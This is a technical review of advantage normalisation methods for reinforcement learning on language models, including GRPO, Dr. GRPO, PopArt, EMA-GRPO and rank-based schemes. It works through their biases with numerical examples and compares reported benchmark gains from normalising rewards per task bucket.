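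Hessel and colleagues measured results on a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is a human. PopArt raised the median score across games from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with the original rewards. This is strong evidence for rescaling when scores differ by orders of magnitude, as they do between Atari games. The rewards in a language-model mixture often all lie between 0 and 1, so rescaling has less to correct. PopArt also makes the value network's prediction targets comparable across games, but this benefit doesn't apply to GRPO, which has no value network.

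### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

GRPO does the same kind of reweighting prompt by prompt. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of $p$, the average reward on the prompt is $p$ and the within-prompt spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dr. GRPO therefore follows $\nabla_\theta\, p$, apart from the constant factor for the response's own reward, while GRPO follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2 \arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

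Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this formula for an idealised GRPO that knows each prompt's true success rate. The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the weight on the prompt. The weight is 2 when the policy solves the prompt half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore counts five times as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%. Liu and colleagues call this the question-level difficulty bias. They add that advantage normalisation in reinforcement learning usually covers the entire batch, so every question shares one denominator and the bias does not arise.

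GRPO gives extreme prompts more influence than plain reward maximisation does, but they still don't dominate the update, because the weight multiplies $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which is itself small at the extremes. In a policy with one parameter $z$, the log-odds of a right answer, the success rate changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of $z$. That is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, so under Dr. GRPO the half-solved prompt gets a push 25 times as strong. Under GRPO the push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the half-solved prompt still gets the stronger push, but only by a factor of 5.

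Real prompt groups are finite, which weakens the bias further. Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for groups of $M$ responses, in which the weight on a prompt the model almost never solves levels off at $\sqrt{M-1}$ instead of growing without limit. For 16 responses this limit is 3.9, about twice the weight of a prompt solved half the time. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator also weakens the bias. The larger it is, the closer the objective comes to plain $p$.

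Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaled objective to plain $p$, but they don't recommend a particular objective. With a single training prompt, rescaling doesn't change the goal, because the rescaled objective $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises whenever $p$ does. With many prompts and a sufficiently flexible policy, the best solution is still to put all probability on right answers. They compare the dispute between GRPO and simpler algorithms to the old one over loss functions for classifiers, where the best choice varies from problem to problem. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds, which favours the extremes even more.

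*GoLongRL* is more critical, arguing that prompts of medium difficulty are often the most informative, since the model can solve them but not reliably, and that GRPO shrinks their advantages relative to those of other prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division. It analyses questions with one correct answer each and interprets the division as an adaptive step size. The one-parameter policy shows why this could help. Its success rate has a slope of $p(1-p)$ and a curvature of $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Both are close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a longer step there makes up for the weak gradient with little risk of overshooting. This argument is about the speed of learning, so it doesn't conflict with the view of Davis and Recht, who are mainly concerned with what the algorithm maximises.

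The formula also applies to buckets. In a bucket of 0/1 rewards with a success rate of $m_k$, the pooled variance is $m_k(1-m_k)$, regardless of how difficulty varies between prompts. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation therefore makes the update perform gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt{m_k}$ for each task. Prompts in the same bucket share a denominator, which removes the bias between them, but the bias reappears between tasks. A film-review classification task with a 98% success rate gets 3.6 times the weight of a task with a 50% success rate.

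#### Graded and noisy rewards

With graded rewards, GRPO gives high weight to any prompt whose responses all score nearly the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the danger with a simple model in which each reward is the response's true quality plus random grader error. GRPO's division gives the rewards for every prompt a variance of 1, so when the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of that variance is grader error. For example, two equally good summaries with scores of 0.30 and 0.31 would get advantages of −1 and +1.

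They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chat prompts with scores from a reward model. Leaving out the division by the spread raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing prompts of ArenaHard, though the reported error ranges for the two ArenaHard figures overlap slightly. The model's answers also became a little more varied. On competition mathematics with 0/1 rewards, the division made little difference, as their analysis would predict for a grader without random error.

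Dividing by the bucket's spread would help with part of this problem. If the responses to one prompt score alike, the rest of the bucket keeps the denominator from becoming tiny, so the advantages stay small. It can't help when the grader's errors are much larger than the differences in quality throughout the bucket.

#### When the division moves the optimum

The claim that rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged holds only when each response is simply right or wrong, so it fails for forecasts of random events. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of such events and found that GRPO made them extremely overconfident. PPO, GRPO without dividing by the spread, and RLOO (which uses the mean of the other responses as the baseline) all produced well-calibrated forecasts.

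A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an event occurs 70% of the time, each training prompt records one outcome, and the reward is minus the squared error of the forecast. The policy samples two forecasts, 75% and 65%. When the event occurs, they earn −0.0625 and −0.1225, so the higher forecast is ahead by 0.06. When it doesn't occur, they earn −0.5625 and −0.4225, and the higher forecast is behind by 0.14. On average the two are level:

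$$0.7 \times 0.06 - 0.3 \times 0.14 = 0$$

There is no reason to move away from 70%, which is the right answer. But GRPO turns the gaps of 0.06 and 0.14 into the same pair of advantages, +1 and −1. The higher forecast now has an average advantage of $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and the same holds for any other pair of forecasts, so training pushes them up towards 100%. The division has removed the information that a wrong forecast is penalised more the more confident it is. Using a denominator computed from the bucket would keep this information, because it would divide both gaps by the same number and their weighted difference would still be zero.

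### Which spread determines the size of a gradient?

*QwenLong-L1.5* uses the pooled spread of a bucket, while *GoLongRL* uses the root mean square of the within-prompt spreads. The *GoLongRL* appendix argues for the root mean square if the aim is to give all tasks gradients of similar size.

The argument starts from the expected gradient for one prompt, with the prompt mean as the baseline, and puts an upper limit on its length:

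$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[(R - \mu_q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big]\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_o\Big[(R - \mu_q)^2\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The appendix then assumes that the norm $\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|$ varies only modestly compared with the reward deviations. If the norm is close to a constant $c$, the right-hand side is about $c^2\sigma_q^2$. The average over all prompts of a task is $c^2$ times the mean of $\sigma_q^2$, so the scale of the task's gradient is

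$$c\,\sqrt{\text{mean}_q\big(\sigma_q^2\big)}$$

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes differences in difficulty between prompts from the advantage's numerator, but the pooled spread still includes them. A bucket that mixes easy and hard prompts therefore has a larger denominator, and smaller advantages, than a bucket of uniform difficulty with the same within-prompt spread.

For the four prompts, using prompt means and the pooled spread gives a root mean square advantage of 0.87 for mathematics and 0.58 for summaries. The summaries lose influence only because document D is easier than document C. With *GoLongRL*'s denominator, the root mean square is 1 in both buckets.

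This settles the size of the advantages, but equal advantages give gradients of equal size only under the assumption that the gradient of a response's log-probability has a similar typical norm in every task. That is doubtful when some tasks need much longer responses. The gradient is a sum over the response's tokens, whose contributions are uncorrelated, so their expected squared norms add up. If every token contributes equally, a response that is 16 times as long has a norm 4 times as large. The loss that *GoLongRL* uses in training also divides by the total number of tokens in the prompt group, a step that the derivation leaves out. With this division, the longer responses end up with a quarter of the norm of the shorter ones.

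The inequality is also only an upper limit. If a grader assigned scores at random, the rewards would vary widely, but the expected gradient would be zero. The right-hand side measures the size of single responses' contributions, and if a task's grader is unreliable, most of that size is noise.

Prompts on which all responses get the same reward have a within-prompt spread of zero, so they lower the average used in the *GoLongRL* denominator. In a 0/1 task, for example, the policy might solve one prompt in ten half the time, always solve half of the others and never solve the rest. The pooled spread is 0.5, so dividing by it gives a right answer to one of the half-solved prompts +1.0, the same as under GRPO. The *GoLongRL* denominator is only $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.25} = 0.16$, which gives the same answer +3.2. Because *GoLongRL* aims for equal influence for every task, the task keeps its full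 influence, but all of it comes from a tenth of its prompts. The pooled spread is the better choice here for a developer who wants a task's influence to shrink once the policy has little left to learn from it.

### The four prompts under five formulas

The table gives the advantage of the best and worst response to each prompt. The mixed form subtracts the prompt mean and divides by the pooled bucket spread. The batch spread is 0.37, the bucket spreads are 0.50 and 0.062, and the within-prompt spreads are 0.433 for A and B and 0.036 for C and D.

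| Response | Reward | Batch z-score | Bucket z-score | GRPO | Mixed form | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | +1.62 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| A, wrong | 0 | −1.08 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| B, right | 1 | +1.62 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| B, wrong | 0 | −1.08 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| C, best | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0 | +1.39 | +0.81 | +0.05 |
| C, worst | 0.20 | −0.54 | −1.62 | −1.39 | −0.81 | −0.05 |
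| D, best | 0.40 | 0 | +1.62 | +1.39 | +0.81 | +0.05 |
| D, worst | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.81 | −0.05 |
| *Weight of summaries relative to mathematics* | | 1 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 1 |

The best summary of C and the worst summary of D both have a reward of 0.30. The batch z-score gives both of them −0.27 and the bucket z-score gives both of them 0, because neither formula considers which document a summary belongs to. The formulas with a prompt mean give them different advantages. Under the batch z-score, no summary has a positive advantage.

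The bottom row shows the ratio of the two buckets' weights in the expected update, which depends only on the denominators. The batch z-score and Dr. GRPO have the same ratio, so they push the policy in the same direction on average, even though they give the best summary of C different signs. The bucket z-score and the mixed form also share a ratio. Within each pair, the expected updates differ only in length, and the version with a prompt mean has less noise.

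Dr. GRPO has little noise but leaves the summaries with advantages of at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.75 for mathematics. The mixed form and GRPO both give the summaries advantages similar in size to those of the mathematics responses. The two methods look almost interchangeable in this table because A and B have the same within-prompt spread, as do C and D. For the same reason, the *GoLongRL* denominator would give exactly GRPO's numbers here. The mixed form and GRPO would differ on a mathematics prompt with one right answer in sixteen, where GRPO would give that answer an advantage of +3.87 and the mixed form, with the bucket spread still at 0.50, would give it +1.88.

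## How do current systems compute bucket statistics?

Most current methods subtract the mean reward of the prompt group and divide by a spread computed for the task bucket. They differ mainly in how they compute that spread. Some use only the current batch, while others keep a running average. Only some count differences in difficulty between prompts as part of the spread. AgentRL also computes the mean over the bucket. Two methods use ranks instead of a mean and a spread: G²RPO, from *OpenVLThinkerV2* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and TACE, from *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

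| Method | What it subtracts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt, multi-task version (Hessel and colleagues) | value network's prediction for the current state | running standard deviation of the task's returns |
| Task-specific advantage estimation (*QwenLong-L1.5*) | prompt mean | standard deviation of the task's rewards in the current batch |
| EMA-GRPO (Feng and colleagues) | prompt mean | running standard deviation of the task's rewards |
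| TMN-Reweight (*GoLongRL*) | prompt mean | root mean square of the task's within-prompt spreads in the current batch |
| Task advantage normalization (Zhang and colleagues) | mean of the task's token-level advantages | standard deviation of the same advantages |
| G²RPO and TACE | nothing; they convert ranks into advantages | nothing |

As before, $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are a prompt's mean and spread, and $m_k$ is the bucket mean. In each formula below, $\sigma_k$ is whatever spread the method uses for bucket $k$.

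### PopArt: running moments for each task

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced PopArt so that one algorithm could learn Atari games without clipping their rewards. Rewards in Pong lie between −1 and +1, whereas eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. A network that predicts future scores must handle both ranges, and the range can also change as the player improves.

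Their algorithm therefore keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running second moment $\nu$ (the average of the squares). Each time it observes a return $G$, it updates both:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\mu + \beta\, G, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\nu + \beta\, G^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly old returns lose their influence. The network then learns to predict the normalised return $(G-\mu)/\sigma$.

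This creates a new problem. The prediction in points is $v = \sigma n + \mu$, where $n$ is the network's output, so every change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change the predictions for all states at once. Suppose that $\mu = 20$ and $\sigma = 10$, and that the output for some state is 0.5, which means 25 points. If the statistics move to $\mu' = 30$ and $\sigma' = 20$, the same output means 40 points, although nothing new has happened in that state. PopArt compensates by changing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ of the network's last layer:

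$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

In the example, this changes the output from 0.5 to −0.25, which still represents 25 points. PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

The algorithm updates the statistics before it trains on the new return, so an unusually large return already counts in its own denominator. If the return lies a distance $d$ from the old mean, it lies $(1-\beta)d$ from the new one, and the new variance is $(1-\beta)\sigma^2 + \beta(1-\beta)d^2$. The normalised return therefore satisfies

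$$\left|\frac{G-\mu'}{\sigma'}\right| = \frac{(1-\beta)\,|d|}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)\sigma^2 + \beta(1-\beta)d^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.0001$ the limit is just under 100, however many points the game hands out.

The original version has one pair of statistics. Hessel and colleagues gave each task its own pair and its own value network output, so a return from one game updates only that game's statistics and output. All games share one policy, which takes the game state as input but not a task label, so the trained agent doesn't need a label to play. The methods for language models also don't need a task label after training, because they use it only to compute advantages during training.

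GRPO has no value network, so it does not need the half of PopArt that preserves the network's predictions. EMA-GRPO uses the other half, the running moments. Van Hasselt and colleagues left open whether mean and variance are always the best statistics for normalisation, and discussed percentiles as an alternative. The rank methods are close to that idea.

### QwenLong-L1.5: the task's spread in the current batch

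*QwenLong-L1.5* computes $\sigma_k$ from the current batch at every step. Since a batch might otherwise contain few prompts from some task, a special sampler fills each batch with equal numbers of samples from five task types: multiple choice, reasoning across several passages, general reading comprehension, dialogue memory, and calculations over a collection of documents. The batch size is 128, with 8 responses per prompt. If that means 128 prompts, each bucket has about 26 prompts and 205 responses from which to estimate $\sigma_k$.

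The report gives two reasons for using the task's spread: dividing by each prompt's own spread, as GRPO does, introduces a bias, and the whole batch's spread mixes tasks with different reward distributions. According to the report, the task's spread is also generally larger than the prompt's, which prevents excessively large updates. This is expected because the task's spread also includes differences between prompts. In a bucket of 0/1 rewards with a success rate of 50%, $\sigma_k$ is 0.5, the largest spread that any of its prompt groups can have. A prompt with one right answer in eight has a spread of 0.33, so GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, while QwenLong-L1.5 gives it +1.75.

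### EMA-GRPO: a running spread

Feng and colleagues keep the prompt mean but estimate the spread over many steps with an exponential moving average (EMA), in which each step counts slightly less than the next. For task $k$, the update is

$$m_1 \leftarrow 0.99\, m_1 + 0.01\,\text{mean}(R), \qquad m_2 \leftarrow 0.99\, m_2 + 0.01\,\text{mean}(R^2)$$

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{m_2 - m_1^2}, \qquad A_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_k},\, -5,\, 5\right)$$

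where the means run over the task's rewards in the current batch. With a decay of 0.99, the weight of a batch halves every 69 steps.

The paper gives the same expression, $\text{mean}(R)$, for both moments, so the square in $\text{mean}(R^2)$ appears to be missing. The formula for $\sigma_k$ only makes sense with the square. Omitting it would make no difference for 0/1 rewards, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. But for scores between 0.2 and 0.4 with a mean of 0.3, the unsquared version would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 - 0.09} = 0.46$, when the true value is at most 0.1. If a task's mean reward exceeds 1, which is possible for some of the video tasks, the unsquared version would require the square root of a negative number. The omission is most likely a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method from the paper should add the square.

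The clipping limits large values at the start of training, when the running estimate has not settled. If both moments start at zero, the first update for a 0/1 task with a 50% success rate gives $\sigma_k = 0.07$ instead of 0.5. A right answer to a prompt the model solves half the time would then get +7.1, which the clip reduces to +5. By the third step the unclipped value has fallen to about +4.1. Adam's simple correction for moving averages that start at zero would also work here.

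A running estimate of the spread also increases when the task's mean score changes. Suppose the summaries in a bucket have a pooled spread of 0.062 within every batch, but their mean score jumps from 0.3 to 0.5. After 69 steps, the old and new levels each have about half the weight. The distance between them adds 0.01 to the variance, so $\sigma_k$ is 0.117 and the advantages are only about half as large as intended. Gradual improvement causes a smaller error of the same kind. Hu and colleagues criticise EMA-GRPO for this kind of lag, and point out that a single extreme reward can inflate the denominator for many steps.

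Hu and colleagues instead describe a running average of the prompt groups' standard deviations $\sigma_q$, rather than of the moments of all the task's rewards. Averaging the $\sigma_q$ leaves out differences between prompts, so the two versions can weight tasks differently. For prompts A to D in the earlier example, the summaries would have 8.1 times the weight of mathematics in the version from Feng and colleagues, and 12 times in the version from Hu and colleagues.

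Feng and colleagues also discard responses to a prompt when all of them are right or all are wrong. These responses have zero advantage, but they can still affect the spread if the code updates the moments before discarding them. Suppose the policy always solves 90% of a task's prompts and solves the remaining 10% half the time. The success rate is 95%, so the spread over all prompts is 0.22, and a right answer to one of the harder prompts gets an advantage of +2.3. If the code discards the always-solved prompts first, the spread is 0.5 and the same answer gets +1.0.

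### TMN-Reweight: within-prompt spreads and a difficulty weight

*GoLongRL* divides $R_i - \mu_q$ by the root mean square of the task's within-prompt spreads. It then adjusts the result, written $\hat{A}_i$ here, for difficulty.

TMN stands for "Task-level Mean Normalization", a slightly misleading name because "mean" refers to the average of the prompts' squared spreads. The baseline is still the prompt mean.

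For the difficulty weight, the algorithm computes a threshold for each prompt, mostly from the prompt's own mean and partly from the task's. It then estimates a pass rate $\hat{p}$, the share of responses that score above the threshold:

$$\tilde{\mu}_q = 0.8\,\mu_q + 0.2\,m_k, \qquad \hat{p} = \text{share of responses with } R_i > \tilde{\mu}_q, \qquad w = e^{\,0.5 - \hat{p}}$$

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i \cdot w & \text{if } \hat{A}_i > 0 \\ \hat{A}_i \,/\, w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

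The weight $w$ runs from 0.61 for the easiest prompts to 1.65 for the hardest. On a hard prompt, the rule enlarges the advantages of the rare successes and shrinks those of the many failures, which could otherwise destabilise training. On an easy prompt it does the opposite, so training reinforces answers that the policy already gives reliably less strongly, and the policy learns more from its unexpected failures.

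For example, in the first invented batch, the summarisation prompt with the easy document had scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the one with the hard document had scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The bucket mean was 0.3, and the scores within each prompt had a standard deviation of 0.071.

| | Easy document | Hard document |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mean | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Threshold | 0.38 | 0.22 |
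| Estimated pass rate | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight $w$ | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Best summary, before and after weighting | +1.41 → +1.10 | +1.41 → +1.82 |
| Worst summary, before and after weighting | −1.41 → −1.82 | −1.41 → −1.10 |

This works for graded rewards because the threshold is the task's mean. If it were the prompt's mean, one response in four would score above it for both documents, and the algorithm would rate them as equally difficult. This is because the share of responses above their own average measures how skewed the scores are rather than how hard the prompt is.

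For 0/1 rewards, including the task's mean in the threshold doesn't change $\hat{p}$. The threshold is between 0 and 1 for any mixture of the two means, so the responses above it are exactly the correct ones and $\hat{p}$ is the success rate. Yet *GoLongRL* justifies the mixture with a 0/1 example in which the success rate on a hard prompt, measured from 8 responses, may jump from 0 to 0.125 between batches. The mixture can't reduce that noise. Exact match, multiple choice and numerical answers make up 77% of the dataset, so the mixture can only affect the remaining 23%. The average benchmark score still varied by up to 1.7 points with the mixing proportion, so either the tasks with graded rewards have a surprisingly large effect or much of this variation is noise.

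The different treatment of positive and negative advantages also changes less than it seems to. For a prompt with 0/1 rewards and success rate $p$, the average update depends only on the gap between the advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one, because adding the same constant to both has no effect on average. If the estimated pass rate is accurate, that gap is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,w + p/w}{\sigma_k}, \qquad w = e^{\,0.5-p}$$

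This expression has the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so prompts with success rates of 12.5% and 87.5% both get 1.36 times the weight of a prompt that the policy solves half the time. GRPO gives them 1.51 times the weight. The second step of TMN-Reweight therefore restores much of the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts that the first step removed, and that GoLongRL criticises in GRPO.

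The asymmetry appears in the sum of the advantages for a single prompt, which is zero without the weight. With 2 right answers out of 16, the sum is $+1.34/\sigma_k$, so the step tends to make the sampled responses to that prompt more likely overall. With 14 right answers, the sum is $-1.34/\sigma_k$.

### AgentRL: a second z-score over tokens

Zhang and colleagues normalise after another estimator has already produced advantages. Let $A_{i,t}$ be the first estimate for token $t$ of trajectory $i$. AgentRL collects the estimates for all tokens of all trajectories from task $k$ in the batch, and takes their z-score:

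$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \frac{A_{i,t} - \text{mean}_k(A)}{\text{std}_k(A)}$$

The aim is to stop the model from learning some tasks much faster than others. The experiments use five tasks: household chores in a text world, databases, knowledge graphs, an operating system and online shopping. The sampler takes examples from each task in turn, so they all appear about equally often.

If GRPO supplies the first advantage estimates, they already average zero over each prompt's trajectories. They may not average zero over tokens, because longer trajectories contribute more entries to the pool. In agent tasks, failed trajectories may well be longer, for instance when the agent keeps trying until it runs out of turns. The mean over tokens is then negative, and subtracting it raises the advantage of every token in the task.

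For example, a task might have two prompts with four trajectories each. Successful trajectories have 100 tokens and failed ones have 300. The agent succeeds twice on the first prompt and never on the second.

| Trajectories | Tokens each | First estimate (GRPO) | After task normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, two successes | 100 | +1 | +2.00 |
| Prompt 1, two failures | 300 | −1 | −1.33 |
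| Prompt 2, four failures | 300 | 0 | +0.33 |

The 200 tokens from successes add up to +200 and the 600 tokens from failures on the first prompt to −600. The second prompt contributes 1,200 zeros. The mean over all 2,000 tokens is

$$\frac{200 - 600 + 0}{2{,}000} = -0.2$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4 - 0.04} = 0.6$. The four failures on the second prompt go from 0 to $(0 + 0.2)/0.6 = +0.33$, so the update makes all four trajectories more likely even though none of them succeeded. If successes are longer than failures, the signs reverse, and the update pushes down trajectories from a prompt on which the agent always succeeds.

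If all tokens count equally in the loss, adding the same number to every token's advantage has almost no effect on the average update, for the same reason that a baseline has none. The shift then mostly adds noise, and in any one step it reinforces whatever the agent happened to do. This argument fails if the loss divides each trajectory by its own length. A developer can avoid the problem by dividing by the task's standard deviation without subtracting its mean, which leaves zeros at zero. Leaving out prompts with identical rewards also prevents the positive advantages on the second prompt, but the advantages for successes and failures on the first prompt still shift upwards, to +1.73 and −0.58.

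Tokens from prompts on which all trajectories got the same reward add zeros to the pool and lower its standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the remaining advantages. If only 4% of a task's tokens come from prompts with mixed outcomes and their first estimates are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the remaining advantages grow fivefold. As with the *GoLongRL* denominator, the task keeps its full influence even though all of it comes from a few prompts.

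### G²RPO and TACE: ranks instead of a mean and a spread

Hu et al. and Chen et al. object to all of the methods above for the same reason. Subtracting one number and dividing by another shifts and rescales the reward distribution but doesn't change its shape. An extreme reward is still extreme afterwards, and 0/1 rewards still form two clumps. Two tasks can therefore have the same mean and standard deviation and still produce very different updates.

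Both papers replace the z-score with a table of target values from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algorithm sorts the $N$ rewards in the pool and computes

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(R_i) - 0.5}{N}\right)$$

where the lowest reward has rank 1, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of the bell curve lies. Equal rewards get the average of the values for their ranks. Four different rewards always become −1.15, −0.32, +0.32 and +1.15, whatever their sizes. Both papers derive the formula from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. When the cost is the squared distance and the values lie on a line, the cheapest way is to keep them in order.

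The formulas look identical but are applied to different pools of rewards. G²RPO, as Hu and colleagues define it, ranks over the set of rewards for a task, while Chen and colleagues rank within the current group, the responses that GRPO samples for one prompt. In the earlier example, the best summary of document C and the worst summary of document D both score 0.30. Ranked over the task, they tie in the middle of the eight summaries and both get an advantage of 0, whereas ranked within their prompt groups, the summary of C gets +1.15 and the summary of D gets −1.15. Ranking over the task brings the differences in difficulty between prompts back into the advantages, as a bucket mean does.

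TACE adds a second stage that distributes the advantage over the tokens of a response. The model computes the probability of each token twice, once as usual and once with the correct answer in its input. The difference between the two log-probabilities indicates how well the token fits the answer. TACE ranks these differences within the response, and converts the ranks to normal values $Q_t$ with the same formula. It then computes

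$$u_t = \text{clip}\big(e^{\pm Q_t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{u_t}{\text{mean}(u)}, \qquad A_{i,t} = A_i\, w_t$$

with a plus sign for positive advantages and a minus sign for negative ones. In a successful response, tokens that fit the answer get more of the credit. In a failed one, they get less of the blame. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ (a value chosen here for illustration), the four tokens of a very short successful response would get weights of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. The weights average 1, so this stage doesn't change the total for the response, and they are always positive, so it can't change a sign.

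#### What the ranks discard

Ranks keep the order of the rewards and discard the distances between them. Scores of 0.90, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.40, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, even though the top response in the first set is far better than the others. If the scores differ only because of small errors by the grader, ranking within the prompt group enlarges those errors just as GRPO does. Ranking would also fail on the earlier forecasting example, where the correct update depends on the sizes of the gaps in reward.

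In return, ranks limit how large an advantage can become. A z-score over $N$ rewards can reach $\sqrt{N-1}$ when one reward stands out and all the others are equal. For 8 rewards, Chen and colleagues give a limit of 1.53 with ranks and 2.65 with z-scores. For 256 rewards, the limits are 2.89 and 15.97. The lower limit is useful for scores from a reward model, which may have no upper bound. With 0/1 rewards, however, the reward that stands out may belong to the only right answer to a hard prompt, and ranking then shrinks the most informative advantage in the group.

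On 0/1 rewards, the mapping does much less than the papers suggest. All right answers are tied, and so are all wrong ones, so averaging over ties leaves only two different advantages, not the smooth, symmetric tails that Hu and colleagues describe. With one right answer in eight, the advantages are +1.53 and −0.22, which are no more symmetric than GRPO's +2.65 and −0.38. Within one pool, the mapping just multiplies the z-score by a constant.

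That constant depends on the success rate, so the advantages for a 0/1 task don't have a standard deviation of 1. For a large pool with success rate $p$, a right answer gets the average of the top fraction $p$ of the bell curve:

| Success rate | Right answer, ranks | Wrong answer, ranks | Standard deviation, ranks | Right answer, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 | +1.00 |
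| 10% | +1.76 | −0.20 | 0.59 | +3.00 |
| 1% | +2.67 | −0.03 | 0.27 | +9.95 |

A graded task without ties has a standard deviation close to 1 under the same mapping, almost four times that of the 0/1 task in the last row. Hu and colleagues claim that every task's advantages converge to the standard normal distribution, but that can't be true of tasks with only two possible rewards. Chen and colleagues prove the result only for continuous rewards. In a mixture of 0/1 and graded tasks, ranking therefore leaves an imbalance that dividing by each task's own pooled spread would remove.

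## Does normalising by bucket improve training?

Normalising by bucket probably helps, but usually by only a few points. In all six comparisons in the table below, the model trained with some form of task-level normalisation has the higher average benchmark score. However, each comparison has only one trained model per method, and at least three also changed something besides the normalisation. Five come from teams testing a method of their own. The sixth comes from *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies training data and borrows its normalisation from *QwenLong-L1.5*.

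| Comparison | Model size | Without | With | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 8 billion | 60.5 | 64.0 | nothing |
| *QwenLong-L1.5* | 4 billion | 56.9 | 58.6 | nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 billion | 59.4 | 60.7 or 65.0 | unclear |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 billion | 56.1 | 57.6 | balanced sampling |
| *GoLongRL* | 4 billion | 62.2 | 63.0 | weights for difficulty |
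| Hu and colleagues | 8 billion | 71.2 | 73.4 | rewards for length, limits on entropy |

The rows use different benchmarks, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. (The scores for Feng and colleagues and for Hu and colleagues are plain averages of their published results.)

### Changing only the normalisation

Feng and colleagues report the clearest positive result. They trained a vision model on worked examples, then continued with reinforcement learning using GRPO, Dr. GRPO or their own EMA-GRPO, which divides by a running measure of the spread of each task's rewards. They used a batch size of 128, with 8 responses per prompt.

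| Task group | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating events in time | 31.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Locating objects in an image | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating events in time and space | 27.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking an object | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Segmenting an object | 62.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

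In all six groups, EMA-GRPO outscores both GRPO, by 1.9 to 7.5 points, and Dr. GRPO, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. It is also the only one of the three that never fell below the starting point.

These results support the method more than the explanation for it. If sparse rewards dominate the update under Dr. GRPO, as Feng and colleagues argue, Dr. GRPO should do better than GRPO on questions and worse on the visual tasks. It was only 0.4 points better on questions, but 1.7 points better at locating objects and 2.3 points better at tracking, which both use overlap rewards between 0 and 1.

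EMA-GRPO also improved question answering, the group that supposedly had too much influence before. This may be because the tasks help each other. When Feng and colleagues left out the data on locating events in time, the tracking score fell from 73.0 to 67.2, almost as low as with GRPO.

Another possible reason is the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which has a fixed coefficient of 0.01. Halving every advantage has the same effect on the best policy as doubling this coefficient. EMA-GRPO usually divides by a larger number than GRPO, so its advantages are smaller and the same coefficient keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A GRPO run with a stronger penalty would test whether this matters.

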